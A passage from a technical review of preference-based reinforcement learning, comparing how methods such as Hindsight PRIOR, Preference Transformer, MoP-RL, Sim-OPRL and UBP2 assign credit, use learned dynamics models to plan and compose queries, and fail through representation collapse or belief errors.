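The targets also depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from every reward in both segments, the predicted preference is unchanged, but this segment's sum becomes −2.0. The target for the grip is then −1.2, the lowest of the four instead of the highest. The division makes sense if good segments have positive sums and bad ones have negative sums, because important steps then get most of the credit or blame, but labels on segments of equal length do not guarantee that the sums have these signs.

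### Results with a simulated teacher

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on nine tasks with five random seeds. All the labels came from the Oracle teacher. Label budgets were 100 or 1,000 on the Control Suite and between 400 and 10,000 on Meta-World. The scores are returns for the Control Suite and success rates for Meta-World, both normalised in the same way.

| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best of SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net |
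|---|---|---|---|
| Window open | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Door open | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Drawer open | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Button press | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Door unlock | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| **Meta-World mean** | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 (SURF) |
| Walker | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| **Control Suite mean** | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 (SURF) |

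Hindsight PRIOR has the best average on both Meta-World and the Control Suite, although SURF beats it on the Walker and PEBBLE is ahead by 0.01 on the Quadruped. The abstract's gains of 20% on Meta-World and 15% on the Control Suite match its lead over the average of the four other methods. Against SURF alone, the gains are 18% and 7%.

The Control Suite result is less certain than Verma and Metcalf suggest. They report a significant gain over PEBBLE there (p = 0.008). Their test statistic and p-value correspond to nine pairs of scores, but the table has only three tasks. A paired test on the three average scores gives a p-value of about 0.2.

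The Hindsight PRIOR paper also reports success rates of at least 80% on Meta-World with as little as half the labels. All methods had the same label budget on each task, and the teacher answered questions at regular intervals, so a method that succeeded sooner had used fewer labels by then. On the door-opening task, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for a rival method. That is about a third fewer environment steps, and also about a third fewer labels if the teacher was still answering questions throughout. Training with half the label budget from the start would have separated label efficiency from interaction efficiency.

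On the window task, Verma and Metcalf also reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the teacher's answers. Hindsight PRIOR beat PEBBLE at every error rate. It also did better with 20% wrong labels than PEBBLE did with none, which is striking because an answer carries at most 0.28 bits at that error rate. But this result comes from one task, and Hindsight PRIOR's relative lead over PEBBLE with perfect labels was larger there than on any other Meta-World task, which may explain part of its apparent robustness.

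### What the control experiments rule out

To test whether any extra target would produce the gain, Verma and Metcalf gave every step an equal share of the predicted return. This did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, and clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR, so an extra target alone does not explain the gain. They did not test shuffling the attention weights among the steps, which would have shown whether it matters which steps get the credit or only that the shares are unequal.

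In another variant, they rescaled the attention weights to run from 0 to 1 and applied a softmax, which exponentiates them and makes them sum to 1 again. No weight can then be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another, so this step would flatten any attention pattern with sharper peaks, although they describe it as amplifying the differences. Performance hardly changed, which suggests that the exact sizes of the weights matter little.

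A further control tested whether knowledge of the dynamics helps without any division of credit. It used bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent next states. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give the example of a robot pouring coffee, for which two mugs with slightly different patterns should be nearly the same. A bisimulation metric turns this idea into a distance. Verma and Metcalf trained the vectors $z$ in the reward model's last hidden layer so that

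$$\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert \approx |\hat r_i - \hat r_j| + \gamma\,\lVert \hat z'_i - \hat z'_j\rVert,$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted vector for the next state. If two steps have predicted rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 and their next vectors are 1.0 apart, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ their own vectors should be 1.29 apart.

This objective improved slightly on PEBBLE but fell short of Hindsight PRIOR, so making the reward model dynamics-aware in this way does not account for Hindsight PRIOR's whole gain. The objective is a weak stand-in for dynamics-aware rewards in general, though. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong showed that bisimulation can give all states the same representation when rewards are nearly constant, and a reward model trained on few labels may well predict nearly constant rewards. REED's next-state prediction does not depend on the predicted rewards. Verma and Metcalf did not compare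 against REED, so it is unknown whether dividing credit works better than REED, or whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

Finally, they made $\lambda$ so large that the labels had almost no influence, and the agent learned nothing useful. Attention weights therefore do not supply a reward by themselves. This was predictable, because a reward of 0 for every step satisfies the extra loss perfectly.

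### Are predictive steps the ones people care about?

The premise looks plausible in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. When the character jumps from a platform to a rope, the world model gives high attention to the moment it leaves the platform. Where the character lands depends on where it jumped from, and a person judging the jump would probably focus on the same moment.

Dividing credit with a world model fails when the moment that decides the preference has no effect on what follows. Suppose a robot carries a knife across a kitchen and passes it close to someone's face. The movement is smooth, and the rest of the path would be the same without the near miss. That step is of little use for predicting where the knife ends up, so it gets little credit, even though it would decide most people's preference.

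A more basic problem on the robot tasks is that the Walker's current state and action completely determine its next state, so a perfect predictor could put all its attention on the last step of the segment. That step would then get all the credit, regardless of what happened earlier. Verma and Metcalf found that their model does attend to earlier steps, but nothing in its training requires this.

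Attention can also be a poor guide to what influences what. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, compared attention between objects in transformer world models with the true causes in simulated scenes. On a version of Pong, an ordinary transformer predicted almost as well as one trained to use as few connections as possible (errors of 8.83 and 8.60). But its attention pattern differed from the true causes by an average of 6.4 connections, against 1.5 for the sparse model. For instance, the ordinary transformer wrongly linked the score to the ball's movement. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), transformers routinely give early positions a large share of attention regardless of content. In Hindsight PRIOR, this would credit the start of every segment. Neither paper studied attention over a robot's time steps, so the evidence is indirect.

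The experiments with Hindsight PRIOR cannot show whether the premise is true of people. The simulated teacher added up true rewards with equal weight, so it gave no extra weight to decisive moments. The method must have helped for some other reason, perhaps because the true reward was concentrated on steps with high attention. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and leave the comparison with human attention to future work.

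### Learning the weights from the labels

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) had already proposed learning each step's importance from the preferences themselves. Its model replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A final attention layer produces both. Each position in the segment distributes attention over all the steps, and $w_t$ is the average attention that step $t$ receives. The model trains only on the usual loss on the labels. When the policy trains, it receives $\hat r_t$ without the weight.

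Keeping rewards and weights separate lets a step be both important and bad. In one recording, a four-legged robot got stuck in the corner of a maze and flipped over. The weight rose sharply at the flip, while the reward fell. Hindsight PRIOR's targets all have the same sign within a segment, so it can give a step a negative target only if the segment's sum is negative.

Kim and colleagues provided the labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, and trained policies offline on recorded behaviour. The table shows average scores over eight runs.

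| Tasks | Preference Transformer | Equal weights, no history | Equal weights, with history | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 49 | 20 | 24 | 59 |
| Hopper and Walker | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 75 | 73 | 69 | 79 |

The gain is largest in the maze, where the robot's direction of travel matters. A reward model that used history but weighted all time steps equally did much worse there, so history alone does not explain the gain. But that model also used an older type of network, so the weights may not explain the whole gain. The people and a program using the true reward often disagreed about which segment was better, partly because the program did not account for the robot's direction.

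Learning the weights from labels can hurt performance when labels are scarce. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the Preference Transformer with a plain reward model on eight Meta-World tasks. With 100 simulated labels, the Preference Transformer did worse on seven of them, and its average success rate was 34%, compared with 45% for the plain model. Weights from unlabelled transitions should help most when labels are scarce, but Verma and Metcalf did not compare them with weights learned from labels.

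### Other sources of credit

Gao and colleagues computed the weights using a single expert demonstration. Each step in a labelled segment gets more weight the closer it is to some step of the demonstration, and the weighted rewards go into the Bradley–Terry formula. With 200 labels, the average success rate was 69%, compared with 42% for the plain reward model. The demonstration takes extra human effort, and a step that departs from the expert's behaviour gets little weight even if it is the mistake that decided the preference.

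They also used the same weights in Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss, which tests that part of the method separately. The table gives success rates with 200 labels.

| How the weights enter | Sweep | Pull a handle | Turn a dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum in the preference formula | 75% | 59% | 48% |
| Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss | 37% | 33% | 38% |
| No weights | 23% | 27% | 44% |

With 100 labels, scores with the extra loss were within two percentage points of scores without weights on all three tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra loss conflicts with the loss on the labels. Scores varied widely across the five seeds, and the weights did not come from a world model, so the result is evidence against the extra loss but not against attention as a source of weights.

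Two other methods use data beyond the labels. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes rewards depend on what happens later in the recording. It learns about these later events from unlabelled data. In its small test problem, this method and a standard reward model both predicted every label correctly, so how well they divided credit could be compared only by looking at their rewards for single steps. *PRIMT* (2025) adds artificial variations of recorded behaviour and reports rewards that follow task progress more closely.

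*Tell me why* (2024) has people mark the time steps that decided their preference, which avoids guessing from a world model but takes more effort per label. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects reasons along with preferences and penalises rewards that change sharply from one step to the next. This penalty implies nearly the opposite of Hindsight PRIOR's assumption that a few steps deserve most of the reward.

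*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids dividing credit among time steps. It learns a score for whole segments and trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those from high-scoring segments and equal weight on every action within a segment. On ten Meta-World tasks with 500 simulated labels, the success rate was 78%, compared with 63% or 67% when the method scored each action separately. With 50 labels from each of ten people, it reached 86% on opening a door, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer, but the two performed about equally on pressing a button.

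The recordings in these experiments suit this approach because they came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single steps to work better when a segment mixes good and bad actions, as when a robot grips a cup well and then drops it.

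## Using learned dynamics to plan and to compose queries

REED and Hindsight PRIOR use unlabelled transitions to improve the reward model. Another approach keeps the dynamics model separate and uses it to simulate behaviour. Given a state and a list of actions, the model predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to predict the one after, and so on. This produces a trajectory that no robot has carried out. The agent can simulate hundreds of these trajectories and act on the one with the highest predicted reward. A teacher can also compare two of them as if they were recordings.

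Planning mainly saves environment steps, because the agent tries out actions in the model first. The algorithm can also save labels by asking the teacher about informative behaviour that was simulated in the model but that the agent has never produced.

### Planning with a learned reward

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, combined both uses in a method called MoP-RL. It begins by fitting a dynamics model $\hat f_\phi$ to recorded transitions:

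$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \sum \lVert s' - \hat f_\phi(s,a)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

The second term discourages large weights. The network outputs the change in the state, which the algorithm adds to the current state. For camera images, MoP-RL uses a video-prediction network instead.

The recorded transitions have to cover the behaviour the agent will later plan. Random actions were enough in a simple maze, but for harder tasks Liu and colleagues trained an exploration policy using random network distillation. In this method, one network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to predict the first network's output in the states the agent visits. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states, so the error can serve as a reward for exploring.

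MoP-RL then chooses every action with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that works as follows:

1. Draw a set of action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence in the dynamics model and add up the predicted rewards, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest totals, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and variance of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 1.
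5. After the last round, carry out the first action of the mean sequence, observe the real next state and plan again.

Suppose a plan is one push of strength $a$, with predicted reward $-(a-1)^2$. The first round draws −1.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.5. The best two are 1.1 and 0.6, so the second round draws from a distribution with mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.25. A few more rounds bring the mean close to 1.

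Replanning after every action limits the harm from prediction errors, which build up along an imagined trajectory. Planning also lets new labels affect behavior as soon as the reward model is updated, whereas PEBBLE first has to relabel its replay buffer and retrain its policy.

### Questions from imagined behaviour

The planner simulates far more behaviour than the agent carries out, and MoP-RL uses some of it to query the teacher. At one random step in each episode, it saves a few imagined trajectories from every planning round. Trajectories from the final round alone would be too similar for the teacher to compare usefully, such as pushes of 0.99 and 1.01. Earlier rounds add worse and more varied behaviour. The final round is still useful because it contains the trajectories that the current reward model rates highest, so the teacher soon sees any bad behaviour that the model overrates.

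From this pool, MoP-RL picks the pairs with the highest information gain about the reward, which it estimates with an ensemble of reward networks. All the trajectories saved in an episode start from the same state, so the teacher compares different things the robot could do from that state.

An earlier method, ReQueST, builds its questions from scratch. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

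$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. The algorithm uses four versions of $J$ in turn. They favour disagreement between reward networks, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and distance from the trajectories already labelled. The teacher marks every transition as good, neutral or unsafe, so a 50-step clip takes 50 labels. MoP-RL asks for one label per pair of clips.

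Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a navigation task in which the agent trained in one corner of a square and was then tested from the opposite corner, next to a trap. Methods that drew their queries only from behaviour in the training environment rarely encountered the trap and never succeeded from the new corner. ReQueST could generate queries about any position, so it learned to avoid the trap without visiting it. But it did no better than those methods when the agent was tested from its training corner. The imagined queries therefore helped because the agent later faced situations it had not met in training. These results come from simulated users and three runs per method.

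*CRED* (2026) selects environments as well as trajectories for its queries, since the environment determines which features a comparison can reveal. For example, comparing routes through an imagined room with a puddle on the shortest route can show whether a user would accept a detour to keep a robot off a wet floor, which no comparison in an empty room can show.

### Reward training from noisy demonstrations

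MoP-RL can also train the reward model before the first question if someone provides a few demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, then simulates this policy in the dynamics model, replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks the less noisy of two imagined trajectories from the same state as better, and ranks a real demonstration above any imagined trajectory. It then trains the reward model on these comparisons in the usual way. An earlier method, D-REX, ran the noisy policy in the real environment, which can be slow and dangerous.

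This assumes that random actions make behaviour worse, which is reasonable if the demonstrator is fairly competent. But the rankings always favour the demonstrator's habits, including bad ones, which the teacher then has to correct through labels.

### Savings in labels and in rollouts

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE using a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and skipped close pairs. In the table, a rollout is one run in the environment. The agent explores without labels in the initial rollouts and learns from labels during the later ones.

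| Task and labels | Method | Initial rollouts | Later rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with positions, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 13 of 16 succeed |
| | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 16 of 16 |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 9 of 16 |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 16 of 16 |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 16 of 16 |
| Maze with images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0 of 16 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 4 of 16 |
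| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 11 of 16 |
| Scratching an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −26.9 |

MoP-RL and PEBBLE received the same number of labels on each task, so the experiments do not measure any saving in labels. MoP-RL clearly needed fewer rollouts after the initial ones. In the maze with positions, it needed 30 and PEBBLE needed 200. Including the initial rollouts, however, MoP-RL used more, with 1,030 compared with PEBBLE's 350. On the scratching task, the totals were 2,508 for MoP-RL and 250 for PEBBLE, although MoP-RL also earned a better reward.

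MoP-RL's strongest result is on the maze with images, where it succeeded more often than PEBBLE with the same number of labels and a third of the total rollouts. But PEBBLE tested its reward learning only on low-dimensional states, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to images themselves. They also trained a simulated hopper to do a backflip, using 5,000 rollouts for the dynamics model, but did not compare this with another method.

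### Sharing the cost of a dynamics model

Liu and colleagues argue that many users can share one dynamics model, because a robot's response to an action doesn't depend on what its user wants. By a rough estimate from their figures for the maze with positions, MoP-RL needs fewer total rollouts than PEBBLE for four or more users if PEBBLE repeats all its rollouts for each user. But PEBBLE's initial exploration uses no labels either, so users could share that too. Both methods would then need 1,150 rollouts for five users, and MoP-RL would need fewer for six or more. On the scratching task, MoP-RL would need fewer only with 26 or more users. The experiments did not include several users with different preferences.

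A shared model also has to be accurate for every behavior its users might want. Data from a robot that explored only by walking may not help much in predicting a backflip. Changes to the environment can also require a new model. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained a separate dynamics model for each of six versions of a virtual arena.

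Their study also shows that collecting unlabelled transitions can take a lot of human time. They used ReQueST to train an agent to collect apples without falling off a platform or, in other versions, touching dangerous blocks. Random exploration would have been unsafe, so 20 contractors spent 160 hours steering through the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. One contractor spent ten hours giving feedback for the reward model. Eliminating the reward feedback would have saved only 6% of the human time.

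In return, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which led to over 900 falls even in the best case. Nearly all the remaining falls were contractors' mistakes. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three. Planning was also slow. An episode of 900 steps, about 15 seconds of play, took 15 minutes on 50 machines.

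### A direct measurement of label savings

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that asking about simulated trajectories saves labels. Its method, Sim-OPRL, learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot act in the environment, a restriction that might be necessary when learning to treat patients. It trains several reward networks and finds a good policy for each one in the learned dynamics model. It then simulates these policies and asks about the pair of trajectories on which the reward networks disagree most.

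The table gives the average number of labels needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Imagined pairs (Sim-OPRL) | Pairs from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, a toy problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Cheetah | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
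| Treating sepsis (simulated) | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Asking about imagined pairs instead of the most uncertain recorded pairs reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 on three tasks, 2.9 on the sepsis task, and more than 7 on the toy problem. Questions from the real environment reduced the number further on every task except the toy problem, partly because the method that used them could keep improving its dynamics model.

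Pace and colleagues attribute the savings to asking about policies that might be optimal. Uncertain recordings may show behaviour that no good policy would produce, and Hu and colleagues raised the same objection to disagreement sampling. The objection also applies to MoP-RL's information gain, but less strongly, because the planner's later rounds already concentrate on promising behaviour.

A better dynamics model can itself reduce the number of labels. In Pace and colleagues' analysis, the number needed grows in proportion to

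$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of return and $\epsilon_T$ is the loss that errors in the dynamics model would cause even with the true reward. Suppose the permitted loss is 20 points. If the dynamics model costs 5 points, the reward model may cost another 15. If the dynamics model costs 15, only 5 remain, and the learner needs nine times as many labels. On the toy problem, larger sets of recordings did reduce the number of labels needed, both for Sim-OPRL and for a method that asked about recorded pairs.

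Sim-OPRL penalises simulated behaviour when its dynamics networks' predictions differ. On the toy problem, performance fell when Pace and colleagues removed this penalty from either query generation or the training of the final policy.

### UBP2: seeking out uncertain dynamics

An agent that can act in the environment has a reason to do the opposite. If its dynamics networks disagree about an action, it can try the action and learn from the result. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, build this into the planner, which scores an imagined trajectory of $H$ steps by

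$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\bar q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward, $\sigma^r_t$ measures disagreement about the reward, and $\sigma^d_t$ measures disagreement about the dynamics. The last term estimates the value of what happens after the plan ends and includes its own bonus for disagreement. The three weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically during training.

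Suppose a familiar step has a predicted reward of 0.6 and no uncertainty. An unfamiliar step has a predicted reward of 0.5, a reward uncertainty of 0.1 and a dynamics uncertainty of 0.2. If both uncertainties have a weight of 0.5, the unfamiliar step scores 0.65, so the planner chooses it. RUNE would add a bonus only for the reward uncertainty.

UBP2 plans 7 or 11 steps ahead with the cross-entropy method. It learns the dynamics while acting, so its reported environment steps include those used to learn the model. Its queries compare segments that the agent has actually carried out. When the labels run out, a learned policy replaces the planner.

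Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with between 500 and 10,000 labels per task. The table shows the success rate averaged over a million training steps and all ten tasks.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without uncertainty bonuses or its rule for choosing questions | 62.6% |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 61.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

The second row, which Nabail and colleagues describe as similar to MoP-RL, is hardly better than the two methods that do not plan, so a dynamics model alone did not give a clear advantage on these tasks. Removing only the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered UBP2's average to 69.8%, and removing only the bonus for uncertain rewards lowered it to 75.5%. The second drop could easily be due to chance, since each variant had five runs and results varied widely between runs on the harder tasks.

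Every method had the same label budget on a given task, so the main comparison again does not show how many labels UBP2 saves. Its higher average could instead come from learning faster in the environment. In a separate test on two tasks, Nabail and colleagues reduced the budget and report that UBP2 remained effective. They also tuned the planning distance for each task, and on the sweeping task success fell from 36% to 15% when UBP2 planned 11 steps ahead instead of 7. With camera images as input, UBP2 beat the methods without planning on the Walker but lost to them on the Cheetah.

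Without the rule for choosing questions, the average fell to 69.3%, so the rule contributed about as much as the dynamics bonus. This is surprising because the rule can favour pairs on which the networks already agree. In the published algorithm, a pair's score is the networks' average predicted probability that the first segment wins, plus the standard deviation of their predictions. If three networks predict 90%, 50% and 10%, the pair scores 0.83. If all three predict 99%, it scores 0.99, although its answer would probably improve the networks very little. The rule may work because such pairs contain behaviour the reward model rates highly, so an unexpected answer exposes a serious error.

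### What people can judge from an impossible clip

A dynamics model can produce clips that break the laws of physics. In an example from *RENEW* (2026), one imagined route to a goal takes seven steps, and another takes three because it passes through a wall. Someone judging success at the task may prefer the shorter route. *RENEW* instead asks which clip is more physically realistic and uses the answer to correct the dynamics model.

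The user may prefer the shorter route because they want the robot to arrive sooner, so the preference isn't necessarily a mistake about the reward. The preference becomes harmful when the planner relies on the same faulty model and sends the robot into the wall. The answer is also ambiguous, because the reward model receives the label but not the reason for it. A person who judges by regret and knows that the wall is solid may reject the clip because heading for a wall is a bad move, while someone who looks only at the outcome may choose it.

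Some impossible clips are still useful. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, each question showed a single jump from the starting point to another position, which the agent could not have made. The simulated user's label depended only on where the jump ended, so it was still correct. But in a car-racing game with images, unrealistic clips were hard to interpret, and ReQueST worked best when its clips followed the model's predictions.

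Rahtz and colleagues had contractors judge imagined video in which apples blurred, vanished and reappeared. They told the contractors to treat a doubtful apple as absent, and to give a reward of 0 if they could not tell what was happening. These rules make the answers more consistent, but they also train the reward model to give an unreadable scene the same reward as a blank wall. Predicted rewards rose and fell as apples flickered in the agent's imagined plans. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that poor video caused most of the reward model's errors. Even a dynamics model trained on 100,000 trajectories produced some of these video faults.

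The simulated teacher in MoP-RL computed its answers from the predicted states, so it could not misread a clip. People may need to give more labels than it did if they misread some of the clips. UBP2 avoids this problem by showing only real behaviour, so its queries cannot cover anything the agent has not yet done.

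## How dynamics-aware reward learning fails

Predicting the next state teaches an encoder about the dynamics only if the next state differs noticeably from the current one. On the robot-arm tasks, the two are often nearly the same, because in one step the hand moves a little and the object usually stays where it is. A network can then predict well by repeating the current state and ignoring the action.

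### Collapse on the robot arm

When the input was the arm's state, the distillation version of REED often collapsed, meaning its encoder gave every state the same vector. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the stored states, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

On such data, the network can gain little from learning what actions do. If a set of vectors has an average pairwise cosine of 0.9, a single fixed vector pointing in their average direction has an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$ with them. A predictor that always outputs that vector has a loss of −0.95. The lowest possible loss is −1, so learning what actions do can lower the loss by at most 0.05, and the network can get the same improvement by making its vectors even more alike. For the camera images, with a similarity of 0.7, the fixed vector has a loss of −0.84, so the possible improvement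 is 0.16, about three times as large. These figures are only a rough guide, because REED compares learned representations rather than raw inputs.

After the representation collapses, the reward model gives every step the same reward and predicts every comparison at 50%, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The prediction loss does not reveal the collapse, but measuring how much the representation varies across the buffer would, with almost no extra compute.

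Metcalf and colleagues mark the collapsed conditions in their main table without giving their scores. The distillation version's average of 0.47 seems to count them as zeros and is about the same as PEBBLE's 0.46. On the six locomotion conditions alone, the distillation version averages 0.80 and PEBBLE averages 0.52.

The contrastive loss prevents this failure, but it treats every other state in the batch as a wrong answer, even one nearly identical to the right one. If the arm stays still for a hundred steps, the network has to tell those hundred states apart using differences that don't matter to any user.

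Copying the current state becomes less accurate when the model predicts further ahead. If the hand moves one centimetre per step, it is five centimetres away after five steps. But the later state also depends on the actions in between, so it reveals less about the first action. Metcalf and colleagues found that a longer gap was important for arm tasks with image inputs. It made no real difference with state inputs, where the collapse occurred, so their experiments do not show that longer gaps prevent collapse.

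Similarity may not be the whole explanation either. The image version of REED never collapsed, but it also compares predictions with a larger network and uses batch normalisation, which rescales each feature so that it keeps varying across the batch. Either difference could have prevented collapse.

### Repetitive experience

An encoder that avoids collapse can still overfit to near-copies of the same few movements, which fill the buffer when a policy improves slowly.

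REED's schedule makes this worse because each round of prediction training covers the whole buffer again. On the Walker, REED makes 20 passes over the buffer in each of ten rounds. The network therefore trains about 200 times on the first transitions, which mostly show a robot that cannot walk, and only 20 times on the last ones.

The reward model uses the same encoder, so too much training on dynamics prediction can undo what the encoder learned from the labels. On the sweeping task, Metcalf and colleagues ran this training only at every fifth update of the reward model, with five passes over the data each time, to keep overfitting from making its preference predictions less accurate. Over 200 updates, this schedule cuts the number of passes over the earliest transitions from about 1,000 to 200.

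The encoder may then lag up to 25,000 steps behind the agent, and the user has another setting to choose for each task. In a simulator, researchers can pick the setting that gives the highest true return. Someone teaching a real robot has no true return to compare and would have to hold back some labels for testing. If they held back ten of 50 labels, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. Even an exact measure of accuracy could be misleading, since Tien and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out labels predicted policy quality poorly.

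### Computing time

Metcalf and colleagues list extra computation and training time among REED's limitations. As a rough estimate from their settings, ten rounds on the Walker process about 22 million transitions for each of the three reward networks if each pass covers the whole buffer. That takes 1.8 million updates per network in batches of 12. The policy needs about 500,000 updates, assuming one per environment step, though each policy update is larger. On the Quadruped, where the batches hold 128 transitions, the prediction task takes about 260,000 updates per network.

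Once trained, the reward model needs no extra computation, because it computes rewards without the predictor. During training, the extra computation comes just before each round of questions, so the teacher waits longer. On the Walker, contrastive REED saves at most about 410 labels, or 20 to 34 minutes of answering. This saving is more likely to justify the extra computation if the teacher is an expert than if the teacher is a contractor, because an expert's time costs more.

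### Errors about hidden states

So far we have assumed that the agent observes the full state. A robot carrying an opaque cup cannot see whether the cup is full, so it has to infer this from what it does observe. It forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. To update its belief, the agent predicts how the state will change and then reweights the possible states using the new observation. Both steps use a learned model, so errors in the model cause errors in the belief.

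Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, examine how these errors affect the learned reward. For example, suppose a jolt may have spilled the water just before a ten-step clip begins. The teacher knows the correct probabilities and compares this clip with one of a visibly empty cup. The reward is a weight times the probability that the cup is full.

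| Stage | Correct model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the jolt spilled the water | 20% | 40% |
| Belief that the cup is full | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sum of this feature over ten steps | 8 | 6 |
| Weight that explains an 88% preference for the clip | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An 88% preference corresponds to a gap of 2 in summed reward, so the learner computes the weight as 2/8 = 0.25 with the correct dynamics model, or 2/6 ≈ 0.33 with the wrong one. More labels measure the 88% more precisely but don't correct the 0.33. With that weight, the agent overvalues a full cup relative to other goals, such as speed. The error partly cancels as long as the agent keeps using the same wrong model, because 0.33 × 6 is again 2. It reappears if someone corrects the dynamics model without refitting the reward.

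Zolnouri and Cayci prove a general bound for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With their choice of settings, it has the form

$$\text{reward error} \lesssim \frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $\varepsilon_b$ is the average belief error per step, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on factors such as the segment length and the size of the features. Extra labels shrink only the first term. Halving the second requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. The number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy is proportional to one over the square of the gap between that accuracy and the second term, so it rises steeply as the gap closes. Pace and colleagues found the same pattern for planning with an imperfect simulator.

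### When belief errors stay small

The bound requires that belief errors do not build up over time, but Bayesian updating can magnify them. Suppose the correct probability of a spill is 1% and the agent believes it is 2%. If the agent then hears a splash that is 50 times as likely after a spill as without one, the two probabilities become 34% and 51%, so the error grows from one percentage point to 17.

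Zolnouri and Cayci's stability condition limits this growth:

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

The coefficient $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent starts from different states. It is 1 if the starting state makes no difference and 0 if two starting states have no next state in common. $\kappa_\Phi$ measures the same kind of overlap for the observations that different states produce. The influence of past states must fade quickly enough to offset the errors that enter at each step, and it must fade faster when different states produce very different observations.

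If the condition holds, the expected belief error is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error added in one step. In one of the paper's examples, $\alpha$ is 0.88, so the expected error can reach about eight times the one-step error.

Robot simulators often don't satisfy the condition. In a deterministic environment where two states lead to different next states, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is at least 1, regardless of the observations. Filtering may still work well there, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

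### What the synthetic tests cover

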